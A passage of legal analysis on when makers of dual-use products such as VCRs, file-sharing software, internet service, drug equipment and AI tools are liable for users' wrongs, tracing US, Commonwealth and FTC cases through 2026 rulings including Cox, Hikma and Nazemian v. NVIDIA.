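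Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, borrowed a rule from patent law about "staple articles of commerce", ordinary goods that have uses besides infringement. Under this rule, selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners used the Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which the Court held was lawful. Sony's advertisements urged customers to "build a library" of recordings, but building one did not necessarily infringe copyright. The studios could show only that Sony sold the machine and knew that some buyers would infringe.

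### Grokster's three kinds of evidence

Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. A statistician working for the film studios and other copyright owners found that nearly 90 per cent of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted. A federal appeals court nevertheless ruled for the companies, because people could also use the software to share public-domain books and music that artists had released freely. The court read *Sony* as protecting the maker of any product with substantial lawful uses, unless the maker knew of specific infringements and failed to act on that knowledge.

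The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in June 2005. Justice David Souter explained in the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, that *Sony* only bars courts from presuming a guilty purpose based solely on the design or sale of a product with substantial lawful uses, even if the seller knows that some customers infringe. A plaintiff can still prove that purpose in other ways. Anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, whatever the device's lawful uses. The plaintiff must show that object by "clear expression or other affirmative steps taken to foster infringement".

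Souter singled out three kinds of evidence. One was that both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners had already sued. A StreamCast executive wrote of being ready to "capture the flood of their 32 million users" once Napster closed or began to charge. Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it. Souter concluded without reservation that these efforts showed "a principal, if not exclusive, intent" to bring about infringement.

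Neither Grokster nor StreamCast had tried to build a tool that would keep copyrighted files off its network. StreamCast had also turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring. Souter thought the lack of filters underlined the companies' intent. But in footnote 12 he warned that, without other evidence of intent, a court could not hold a company liable just because it had done nothing to stop infringement, as long as its device had substantial lawful uses. Such a ruling, he wrote, would come too close to undoing the protection that *Sony* gave.

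The remaining evidence was the companies' business model. They charged users nothing and earned their income from advertisements on users' screens, so they gained from heavy use, most of which was infringing. Souter held that this too would not by itself justify inferring unlawful intent. This makes sense, because almost every free service that carries advertising earns more when people use it more. The missing filters and the advertising income therefore counted only because the companies had already shown their intent by courting Napster's users.

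StreamCast's files also contained a draft advertisement that asked, "When the lights went off at Napster ... where did the users go?" The copyright owners could not show that the company had ever published it, but Souter still used it as evidence of StreamCast's purposes. The draft cannot have steered users if they never saw it, yet it helped to defeat the company.

The filters show another difference from the risk-utility test. The studios told the Court that filtering was easy, while Grokster and several computer scientists disagreed. Justice Breyer wrote in a concurring opinion that under *Sony* a judge will not necessarily have to decide who is right. A judge applying the risk-utility test would almost certainly have to decide that.

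### Helping a wrongdoer

Outside copyright and patents, a person who has suffered a wrong can sometimes sue a company for "aiding and abetting" it. In the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), Justice Clarence Thomas described aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The plaintiff must show that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in it, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help. Courts weigh the help and the state of mind together, requiring stronger proof of a guilty mind when the help was slight and inferring one more readily when the help was direct and extraordinary.

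The case arose from an attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017, in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. They alleged that ISIS used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise funds, that the companies knew this and removed too little ISIS content, and that recommendation algorithms showed this content to the people most likely to watch it.

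The Court unanimously ordered the suit dismissed. Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any material with any user who was likely to view it. After setting them up, the companies "at most allegedly stood back and watched". The family had also identified no legal duty to cut off customers who used the service for illicit purposes. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but called it "narrow in important respects" (Howe on the Court, *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, 2023). It depends partly on the allegation that the algorithms treated all content alike, which would not describe a feature that a company built with one kind of wrongdoer in mind.

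Mexico tried to show that kind of targeting in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, which the Court decided on 5 June 2025. Mexico sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they had aided dealers' illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. It needed to prove the makers' complicity because the 2005 federal statute that protects gun makers allows a suit when the maker has knowingly broken a law on gun sales.

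Mexico's allegations about design and marketing were that the makers sold military-style rifles, gave some guns Spanish-language names or graphics alluding to Mexican history, and did not use serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that these allegations "add nothing of consequence". The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of the opinion, including her reasons. Many ordinary customers buy the rifles lawfully. Cartel members may covet the guns with Mexican themes, but so may "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans". Federal law does not require a better design for serial numbers, and failing to improve one is an omission, which rarely amounts to aiding and abetting.

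For contrast, Kagan described Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that the Court had found guilty in 1943. It sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was supplying it illegally. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but this one received 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The firm gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though federal officials had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

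Under Kagan's reasoning, a feature's appeal to criminals does not show that the maker wanted their crimes if the feature also appeals to lawful customers. That is a demanding standard for plaintiffs, and it probably excuses some makers who privately welcome both groups. It also protects the seller of a voice-cloning app that advertises "realistic voices", which both narrators and fraudsters want. However, Mexico's complaint was also weak because Mexico named no rogue dealer and the makers sold to independent distributors rather than to dealers.

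### The rulings of 2026

Cox Communications, an internet provider, received more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 alleging that connections on its network were sharing copyrighted files. Its policy gave subscribers up to 13 strikes, starting with polite requests to stop. Over the two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but upheld liability for contributing to the infringement. In the court's view, Cox had kept serving subscribers it expected to infringe again because it wanted their fees.

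The US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to take the case. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Will Review Cox Communications’ Petition on Infringement Liability for ISPs* (2025) reported that the department saw "substantial tension" between the appeals court's ruling and *Taamneh*. On 25 March 2026 the Court reversed the finding of liability. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service "tailored" to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

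Cox had done neither. It had not promoted infringement, and its warnings and suspensions, however half-hearted, counted as discouraging it. Internet access plainly has uses other than infringement. According to Ochoa, appeals courts had for more than 50 years also held defendants liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, but the Court has apparently abolished that third ground for liability.

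*Hikma v. Amarin*, decided on 4 June 2026, concerned how much encouragement makes a maker liable. Amarin sells Vascepa, a drug that regulators approved first for people with very high levels of certain blood fats and later for reducing heart risk in some patients who take statins. Amarin held patents only on the later use. Hikma sold a generic version with a "skinny label", which leaves out the patented use so that a cheaper drug can be sold for the unpatented one. Amarin claimed that Hikma had still encouraged doctors to prescribe the generic for heart risk. It relied on the label, a patient leaflet, a website, and press releases that called the product "generic Vascepa" and cited Vascepa's sales.

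The appeals court had let the suit proceed because a doctor could plausibly read these statements as encouragement. Justice Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that test and held that Amarin had to plausibly allege that Hikma "actively encouraged infringing uses" (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog, *Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc*). *Navigating Induced Infringement* (Fulara and Wasson, 2026) sets out her reasons. Some of Hikma's statements had an obvious innocent explanation, because the law requires a generic label to match the original except for the use it leaves out. Others were too vague, such as a web page that named the broad category of disease. Amarin also relied on things Hikma had failed to say, which do not count as active steps.

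Jackson allowed the encouragement to be implicit as long as it is "affirmative" and "clear" to the relevant audience, the law firm Proskauer reports. She worried that a looser rule would catch almost any mention of the patented use, "even one warning people against the patented method of use", according to Aldrich (2026), in *Hikma Pharms USA Inc. v. Amarin Pharma, Inc*. Inducement law and defect law treat such warnings in opposite ways. In *Maynard*, the speed-filter case, Snap's own warning to drivers helped the plaintiffs.

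*Hikma* is a patent case, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) notes that the ruling builds on *Cox* and will also matter for copyright claims.

### The argument step by step

Put together, these rulings give the case against a maker the following form:

1. People used the product to commit a wrong.
2. The maker knew that the conduct it was encouraging was wrongful.
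3. The maker took active steps, beyond supplying the product, that clearly encouraged that conduct.
4. It took those steps in order to bring the wrong about.
5. Anyone who purposely gets others to commit a wrong shares responsibility for it, even if the means also have lawful uses.
6. The maker is therefore liable for the wrongs that result.

Plaintiffs can usually establish premise 1, although it rules out liability for an advertisement that nobody acts on. Premise 2 is stricter than the foreseeability rule in defect law. In a 2011 patent case that Ochoa describes, the Supreme Court held that a defendant has not induced a wrong if it merely should have known of the wrong or knew only of a substantial risk. But a defendant who strongly suspects the wrong and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing.

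Most of the recent cases were decided on premise 3. Cox and the social media companies only failed to act, and Hikma's statements were too vague or too ordinary. Premise 4 concerns state of mind, which plaintiffs usually have to prove from the steps and company documents.

The moral argument depends on premise 5. A sceptic could object that a victim suffers the same loss whether or not the seller wanted it. Souter quoted a standard treatise that says courts tend to hold people more responsible for harm they intended. The structure of *Sony* suggests a better answer. The Court protected dual-use products for the sake of lawful users, who lose nothing when a company stops advertising the unlawful use. This answer is weaker when a court also blocks the product. Souter held that once a bad purpose is proven, distributing the tool is part of the wrong, so lawful users may lose the software because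 of what its maker wanted.

A plaintiff must show that users did wrong and that the maker sought this, but does not have to show that fewer users would have done wrong without the maker's encouragement.

### Two identical apps

Suppose two companies sell the open voice-cloning app with identical code. One company, Plain, advertises to audiobook narrators. The other, Wink, runs an advertisement that reads "Ring accounts as the boss. They'll pay." Suppose also that users of each app make 20 fraudulent recordings per 10,000.

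The designs are identical, so neither steers users toward misuse more than the other, and a court applying the risk-utility test should reach the same verdict on both. If a consent check was worth its cost, both apps are defective. But only Wink has encouraged fraud. The Court developed the inducement rule for copyright and patents, so a fraud victim would probably sue Wink for aiding and abetting instead, but the result should be similar. Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant becomes liable for a customer's crime if he takes steps to "promote" it and "make it his own". Wink has arguably done that, while Plain has only sold an app that it knows some people misuse.

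Now suppose Wink's advertisement brings in more fraudsters, and Wink's rate rises to 35 per 10,000. The extra 15 come from the advertisement, not the app. An experimenter who randomly assigned people to the two apps, without showing them any advertising, would find no difference. Wink's conduct has made things worse, but its design is still no more dangerous than Plain's.

Two companies with the same product and the same hopes could get different verdicts because one worded its slogan more carefully. If Wink had written "Be anyone on the phone", it could say that it had actors and pranksters in mind, and after *Smith & Wesson* and *Hikma* that defense would probably succeed. A slogan such as "Your boss's voice, whenever you need it" would be a less clear case, and courts would look at where it ran and what Wink's staff wrote about it.

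A product's design can still be evidence in an inducement case. StreamCast's software let people search specifically for "Top 40" songs, which were bound to be under copyright, and Souter listed this among the signs of the company's purpose. He also counted "instructing how to engage in an infringing use" as an active step to encourage infringement. The menu app's ready-written scam script comes close to such an instruction. Its maker could reply that under *Sony* a court can't infer intent from design alone, and that trainers use the script to teach people about scams. That reply would be more convincing if the app labelled the script as training material. Presets and templates are difficult for inducement law because they are both features and messages. xAI's marketing of image editing in its chatbot Grok raises the same difficulty.

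### Will companies just stop writing things down?

The evidence against StreamCast was unusually rich. Its chief technology officer had written that the company wanted to "get in trouble with the law" because a lawsuit would bring publicity. A company with competent legal advice would not put this in an email. Critics worry that if liability depends on proof of purpose, makers will avoid recording their intentions but otherwise behave the same way.

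A company can hide its intent to encourage misuse only to a degree. If it wants fraudsters as customers, it has to reach them, and a judge may also understand an advertisement that fraudsters understand. Souter relied on conduct as well as words, including the codes in Grokster's website and the help that both companies gave to users who wrote in about playing copyrighted films. The rule also does some good when companies obey it only on the surface, because it stops the open promotion that reaches people who would not have thought of the misuse themselves.

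The worry has nevertheless grown since *Hikma*. In *Grokster*, the copyright owners found the damaging emails through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Amarin's case failed on a motion to dismiss, which comes before discovery. A plaintiff now needs clear public encouragement, or a leak, to reach discovery, so a company that is careful in public can defeat an inducement claim even when its private documents would have proved it. Defect law works better against such a company, because a jury can compare its design with a safer one without knowing what anyone wrote.

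### Sotomayor's objection to the two routes

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's reasons. She argued that neither *Sony* nor *Grokster* limited plaintiffs to two theories of liability. Souter had written that *Sony* did not displace other theories, and aiding and abetting is one of them. She also pointed to a 1998 statute that protects internet providers from copyright claims if, among other things, they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. She wrote that providers who face no realistic risk of liability have no reason to qualify for that protection.

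Thomas replied that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement and that the Court was "loath to expand" such liability beyond its precedents. He read the 1998 statute as creating defences but no new duties. Even Ochoa, who preferred Sotomayor's approach, concedes that Thomas's rule is easy to predict. But Ochoa complains that the majority gave almost no argument for stopping at two routes to liability, and the passages Sotomayor quotes from *Grokster* support her.

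Sotomayor's approach could produce different results for AI companies. She would infer intent to help if a provider knew that a particular person was substantially certain to commit the wrong with its service. Cox did not know this because a notice identified only a connection. Anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have been the infringer, and at the universities and hospitals Cox served, thousands of people shared a connection. A company that runs a chatbot or a cloning app can often link a request to one account and read what the user typed. If it saw an account holder draft several scam calls and kept serving that person, Sotomayor's reason for excusing Cox would not apply. Under the majority's rule, at least in copyright, continuing to serve that person would still not count as encouragement.

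### Products, services and control

Ochoa's own objection is that the majority treated a service as if it were a product. Sony sold a video recorder and had nothing more to do with the buyer. It knew that some customers would infringe but could not tell which ones. A service provider deals with its customers month after month and may learn that a specific one is breaking the law. Ochoa thinks the real question is whether the provider must then stop serving that customer.

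In a 1982 trademark case, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is responsible if it "continues to supply its product" to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Ochoa observes that the Court disapproved virtually the same standard in *Cox*, and he expects defendants in trademark cases to challenge the 1982 standard.

Defenders of the majority can answer that losing internet access is a severe penalty for an alleged infringement and would affect everyone in the house. Ochoa accepts that point. They can also say that continuing to serve a customer is not encouragement, so a duty to stop belongs in negligence law or a statute. This second answer correctly explains why Cox did not *induce* infringement, but not why inducement should be almost the only basis for liability. The severity of losing access also matters less for AI tools, because someone who loses a voice-cloning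 app can still bank, work and see a doctor.

Copyright owners can also claim "vicarious" liability. A company is vicariously liable for an infringement, whatever its purpose, if it had the right and ability to supervise the activity and a direct financial interest in it. The Court did not change this doctrine in *Cox*. Cox had already avoided vicarious liability because its subscribers paid the same flat fee whether or not they infringed. Ochoa expects plaintiffs to try the doctrine next against services funded by advertising. An AI company that charged for each image or recording would find Cox's flat-fee defence harder to use.

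### Authorising a wrong in Commonwealth law

Control over the means of copying matters more in Australia, Britain and Canada. Their copyright statutes make it an infringement to "authorise" someone else's infringement, and judges in the three countries have read that word very differently.

The High Court of Australia took the broadest view of this liability in *University of New South Wales v Moorhouse* (1975). A graduate had used a self-service photocopier in the university's library to copy a story from a book by Frank Moorhouse. The university had not urged anyone to infringe, but the court held that it had authorised the copying and that its copyright notices were not enough to avoid liability. Justice Jacobs reasoned that by offering the machines for general use, beside shelves of copyrighted books, the university had extended an unqualified invitation to copy, and that it did not need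 to know of any particular infringement to be liable. Justice Gibbs reasoned that someone authorises infringement if they control the means of copying, have reason to suspect that people will use it to infringe, and take no reasonable steps to limit it to lawful uses.

On Jenny Davis's scale, the photocopier only allowed copying. Jacobs treated that permission as an invitation because nothing qualified it. In contrast, footnote 12 of *Grokster* bars American courts from finding liability based only on a missing safeguard.

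Britain's House of Lords took a much narrower view in *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988). Amstrad sold a hi-fi system with two cassette decks that could copy a tape at high speed. It advertised that owners could copy their favourite cassettes, and noted in small print that some copying required permission. Lord Templeman held that to authorise an act is to grant, or claim to grant, the right to do it. Amstrad had given its customers the power to copy but had not claimed to give them the right. He distinguished *Moorhouse* because the university still controlled its photocopier, while Amstrad had no control over a machine after selling it. He also rejected a claim of inducement, because an advertisement to the general public did not procure any identifiable infringement.

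In *CCH Canadian v Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), legal publishers sued over self-service photocopiers in a Toronto law library. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada, declined to follow *Moorhouse*, which in her view tilted the balance too far towards copyright owners. She held that to authorise infringement is to "sanction, approve and countenance" it, and that courts should presume that someone who lets others use equipment approves only of lawful use. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that the library had a certain relationship with, or degree of control over, the person who infringed.

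| Case | What the defendant offered | Encouragement | Control after supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moorhouse* (1975) | Photocopier beside library books | None beyond the offer itself | Yes | Liable |
| *Amstrad* (1988) | Double cassette deck | Advertising that boasted of copying | None | Not liable |
| *CCH* (2004) | Photocopier in a law library | None | Over the machines, but too little over users | Not liable |
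| *Grokster* (2005) | Free file-sharing software | Courting of Napster's users | Little or none | Companies lose their early victory on proof of intent |

If Plain's and Wink's users were infringing copyright instead of committing fraud, the companies' liability would depend on the country. Wink's advertisement would matter most in the United States. Under Templeman's reasoning, it might make no difference as long as Wink sold the software outright and did not claim that it could license anyone to infringe. Under Gibbs's test, both companies would be equally exposed if they ran the app on their own servers and did nothing to limit its misuse, because both would control the means of infringement and have reason to suspect that some customers were infringing.

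Most AI companies run their models on their own servers, so their control over use is closer to the university library's than to Amstrad's. Australian law has since become more cautious about inferring liability from such control. In 2000 Parliament amended the Copyright Act to direct courts to consider the defendant's power to prevent the infringement, its relationship with the infringer, and any reasonable steps it took. In 2012 the High Court held that iiNet, an internet provider that had received thousands of notices much like Cox's, had not authorised its customers' file-sharing. iiNet's only power over the infringement was to end a customer's contract. An AI company can usually do something less drastic, such as refusing a single request.

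## Products made mainly for a wrongful use

Some products have so little lawful use that courts infer a wrongful purpose from the product itself. A plaintiff who can prove this doesn't need an advertisement or internal email that shows intent, so careful wording protects a company less than it would against an inducement claim. In copyright, the *Cox* ruling preserved this basis for liability for services "tailored" to infringement. The idea is much older in patent law, and Congress and local governments have adopted versions of it in rules on digital locks and drug equipment.

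### The patent rule on special parts

In *Wallace v. Holmes* (1871), a federal court in Connecticut considered a patent on an oil lamp burner combined with a glass chimney. The defendants sold only the burner and left customers to buy a chimney elsewhere, so they never made or sold the complete lamp. The court still held them liable because the burner was useless without a chimney. A shop that sold chimneys would have been in a stronger position, since chimneys also fit many other lamps.

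Congress put this principle into the Patent Act in 1952. Under 35 U.S.C. 271(c), someone who sells a component of a patented invention is liable for contributory infringement if all of these are true:

- The component is a material part of the invention.
- The seller knows that it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing the patent.
- It is not a "staple article" with a substantial use that does not infringe.

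Someone must also have used the component to infringe the patent. The Supreme Court has read the knowledge requirement to mean that the seller must know of the patent and know that the customer's use infringes it.

The federal appeals court for patent cases treats a lawful use as substantial unless it is "unusual, far-fetched, illusory, impractical, occasional, aberrant, or experimental". Keeping a burner as a paperweight, for example, would not count as a substantial use. But a product used mostly for infringement still falls outside the rule if its remaining use is substantial.

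That limit follows from the reason for the rule. If a part has only one use, a seller who understands the part can't plausibly claim to have intended another. This inference about the seller's intent weakens when a fair number of buyers want the part for something else.

### Three ways to break the rule on digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects "access controls", such as the encryption on a film disc. Under 17 U.S.C. 1201(a)(2), nobody may make or sell a tool for getting round such a control if the tool meets any one of three conditions:

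- (A) Someone "primarily designed or produced" it for that purpose.
- (B) It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that.
- (C) The seller, or someone working with the seller, knowingly markets it for that purpose.

Condition A concerns design, B concerns use, and C concerns marketing. Meeting any one of them is enough, whereas a patent owner has to satisfy every part of section 271(c). A general-purpose program for inspecting software probably wouldn't meet A or B, but its seller could break the law under C by advertising it as a way to unlock films. Someone who sells a program written to unlock films can break the law under A even without advertising it.

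The statute also applies to any "component, or part thereof". That wording mattered in the court dispute between film studios and 321 Studios over the company's DVD-copying software. 321 Studios argued that people could use the software to make back-up copies and to copy discs without encryption. In 2004 a federal judge in California ruled for the studios. The judge reasoned that part of the software existed only to get past the encryption, and that what buyers later did with their copies was no defence.

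### Pipes, clips and likely customers

The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, novelties and smoking accessories, challenged the ordinance as too vague before the village had enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in 1982. The Court interpreted "designed for use" to cover at least an item "principally used with illegal drugs by virtue of its objective features", meaning features the manufacturer gave it. It interpreted "marketed for use" to refer to how the retailer deliberately displayed and promoted the goods.

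A lower court had worried about an ordinary paper clip sold beside *Rolling Stone* magazine, since a clip can hold the end of a cannabis cigarette. The Supreme Court replied that this possibility would matter only if the village prosecuted someone over it. A paper clip's objective features are innocent wherever the shop displays it, so of the two phrases, only the one about marketing could apply to it.

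*Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) concerned a federal ban on equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. Officers had seized pipes, scales, clips and drug-diluting powders from an Iowa business. The Court held that "primarily intended" referred to an item's likely use, not the seller's state of mind. The government had to prove that the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs, but it did not have to prove what the seller knew about any particular customer.

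That standard is much lower than the one in *Cox*, where knowing that some subscribers would infringe was not enough. The difference is easier to defend when the product itself appeals to a narrower group of customers. An internet provider that knows about piracy still has millions of subscribers who use its service for other things, whereas a shop that knows most of its customers use a particular pipe for illegal drugs has few innocent buyers.

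The federal statute also told courts to consider evidence such as instructions, advertising, the item's share of the shop's total sales, and its lawful uses in the community. A pipe's classification can therefore depend on how sellers promote it and how customers use it, so it could change over time even if the pipe's shape stays the same.

| Rule | Design | Use | Sales talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent rule, section 271(c) | Required: especially made or adapted to infringe | Required: no substantial lawful use | Not required |
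| Digital locks, condition A | Enough alone | Not required | Not required |
| Digital locks, condition B | Not required | Enough alone | Not required |
| Digital locks, condition C | Not required | Not required | Enough alone |
| Hoffman Estates ordinance | "Designed for use" | Helps to show what the design is for | "Marketed for use" |
| Federal drug-equipment ban | "Designed for use" | Likely use decides what is "primarily intended" | Evidence of likely use |

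### Which thing is on trial?

Each of these rules has to be applied to a particular unit. A pipe is a fairly obvious unit. Software is harder, because a maker can sell a hundred functions in one program. If a court judges the whole program, the maker can escape liability for a harmful function because the others are lawful. If it judges each function separately, the maker may be liable for a small feature of an otherwise useful product.

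Patent courts faced this problem before AI companies did. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), the defendant sold optical disc drives that had both infringing and non-infringing uses, but the patent owner argued that they contained components whose only use was to carry out its patented method. The appeals court held that a seller cannot escape liability by embedding such a component in a larger product with an "additional, separable feature". Otherwise, anyone could avoid liability under section 271(c) by attaching the component to something harmless before selling it.

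A year later, in *Lucent v. Gateway*, the same court considered the date-picker in Microsoft Outlook, a pop-up calendar that let users choose a date without typing it. Outlook as a whole clearly had other uses, but the court judged the date-picker alone and upheld the finding of infringement. It then threw out a damages award of about $358 million, partly because the date-picker was a small part of Outlook. A court can therefore judge one feature when deciding liability and consider the whole product when setting damages.

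### The scripts in Nazemian v. NVIDIA

The chipmaker NVIDIA offers the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that companies use to build language models. A group of authors allege that the toolkit came with scripts for downloading and preparing a training dataset called The Pile. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), the authors say The Pile included about 196,640 books from an illegal online library, their own among them. They sued NVIDIA for its own copying and for contributing to its customers' copying.

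In a brief on the effect of *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) defended the toolkit as a whole, arguing that customers could use it to prepare lawful data, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. It said the download step was optional and off by default, and that users had to modify the script before it would fetch anything. It added that this part of the toolkit worked with any dataset, including the customer's own. NVIDIA warned that if the authors' theory succeeded, any general-purpose software could create liability because of what customers did with it.

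In *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the authors' lawyers, Nath and colleagues (2026), replied that they were attacking "standalone tools", not the rest of the framework. NVIDIA had compared its toolkit to Microsoft Word, which can open a pirated document as easily as a lawful one. The lawyers answered that the comparison would be fair if Word had a function that automatically downloaded pirated works into the document. They also quoted a statement, attributed to NVIDIA, that its code could download and extract 30 of The Pile's files in about 70 minutes. They said NVIDIA had seen that copying the dataset was slow and had built something to make it faster.

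On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim. He accepted the authors' focus on the scripts, which he wrote were "alleged to have no other purpose than to speed up" infringement, unlike Sony's video recorder and Cox's internet service. On knowledge, he relied on the allegation that NVIDIA had trained its own models on The Pile before giving customers a way to download it. Loeb & Loeb report that he also found inducement adequately alleged, because writing and distributing such code can itself be an active step. A plaintiff doesn't have to show advertising, which is only one example of encouragement.

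TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026) omits the words "alleged to" from its headline, which presents the allegation as a finding, although the article quotes the judge's sentence in full. Tigar was ruling only on a motion to dismiss. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) points out that the authors still have to prove that NVIDIA designed the scripts with infringing intent and that The Pile contained their works.

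The claim about the scripts may have other problems too. NVIDIA says nobody has alleged that a particular customer used its tool to download The Pile. If no customer did, the scripts could not have contributed to a direct wrong. NVIDIA also argues that training a model on books is fair use, a defence that makes some unlicensed copying lawful. If that defence covered the customers' downloads, the claim would fail as well.

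The parties dispute how to describe the scripts. A program with The Pile's address written into it is much more specific than one that downloads from any address a customer types in. But The Pile held more than the disputed books, and a customer might have wanted the other portions. NVIDIA maintained that it had trained one of its models only on other portions. The authors respond that the scripts offered no way to get those portions without copying the books. If that is right, the lawful material doesn't give the scripts a separate lawful use, because every run includes the infringement.

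Tigar dismissed a further claim that NVIDIA was vicariously liable, but allowed the authors to amend it. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining the books. In November 2026 they filed a new complaint that widens their accusations that NVIDIA helped others to infringe. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) reports that they now also accuse NVIDIA of sharing pirated books directly with business partners. That would be a simpler wrong than supplying a script, and the unit of judgment would hardly matter. A trial is some way off, since Tigar's March 2026 *Scheduling Order* set the hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action for August 2027.

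### Rytr's template for reviews

Rytr sells a writing assistant with templates for different kinds of text. Its "Testimonial & Review" template produced a detailed review from very little input. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, accused Rytr of breaking the federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* quotes the central charge, that the template's "likely only use" was to help produce fake reviews. The agency said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

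The complaint used two legal theories. The first was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this doctrine, a company is responsible for giving others the means to mislead the public. The second was unfairness, which requires that a practice cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the agency approved an order that banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The ban did not cover the rest of the writing assistant.

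Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers, smartphones and word processors, since someone can use any of them to write a false advertisement. He wrote that making a generative AI tool illegal because a customer might commit fraud with it threatened to turn "honest innovators into lawbreakers".

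By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and a White House plan had told the agency to revisit orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency announced on 22 December that it was withdrawing the order, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The vote was 2–0, and Rytr agreed. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the legal reasons. It lists situations in which courts and the agency have accepted the means-and-instrumentalities theory, and explains why Rytr fitted none of them:

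- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. Rytr had not written any such material itself.
- A product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had a legitimate use, because an honest customer could ask it for a first draft and then edit it.
- A supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

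The unfairness theory failed for similar reasons. The complaint did not adequately allege that the template injured anyone, and it gave no evidence for its claim that lawful uses were negligible. The agency concluded that the order corrected no violation and therefore only burdened innovation.

Ferguson's pencil comparison is weak because the 2024 complaint concerned a specific template with "review" in its name, and a pencil has no comparable feature. His point about first drafts is much better because it identifies a lawful use for the template itself. Someone who has stayed at a hotel and hates writing may well want help with an honest review. Nobody measured how many of Rytr's customers fit that description.

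A few accounts generated tens of thousands of reviews, which suggests that some were not based on real use, since one person cannot have tried that many products. This evidence better supports a claim that Rytr should have noticed those customers than a claim that the template had only one use. The agency made the second, more ambitious claim without the evidence to support it. No court has reviewed either of the agency's decisions, so a later commission could take up the question again with better evidence.

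### Neovi and the cheques

An older FTC case shows that a service with many lawful uses can still be illegal. Neovi ran a website called Qchex, where customers could create cheques and have them sent by email or post. Customers entered the details of a bank account, and for much of the site's life Neovi did not check that they had any right to draw on it. Small firms could use the site to pay their bills, but many fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. Over about six years, Neovi froze more than 13,000 customer accounts for fraud, after customers had used them to draw cheques with a total face value of more than $400 million.

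In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Neovi had engaged in an unfair practice by creating and delivering cheques when it had reason to know that many were fraudulent. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm and that it had only given them a tool. The court found that Neovi's own conduct had caused harm, so the FTC did not need to prove that Neovi had aided and abetted anyone.

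The FTC's case against Neovi is closer to the risk-utility test, because it depended on a large injury and Neovi's failure to verify who owned the account. The FTC did not have to show that customers used cheque-making mainly for fraud, or isolate a part of the website with no lawful use. The evidence also differed from that in Rytr, because the FTC could count Neovi's frozen accounts, while its complaint against Rytr did not identify any published fake reviews.

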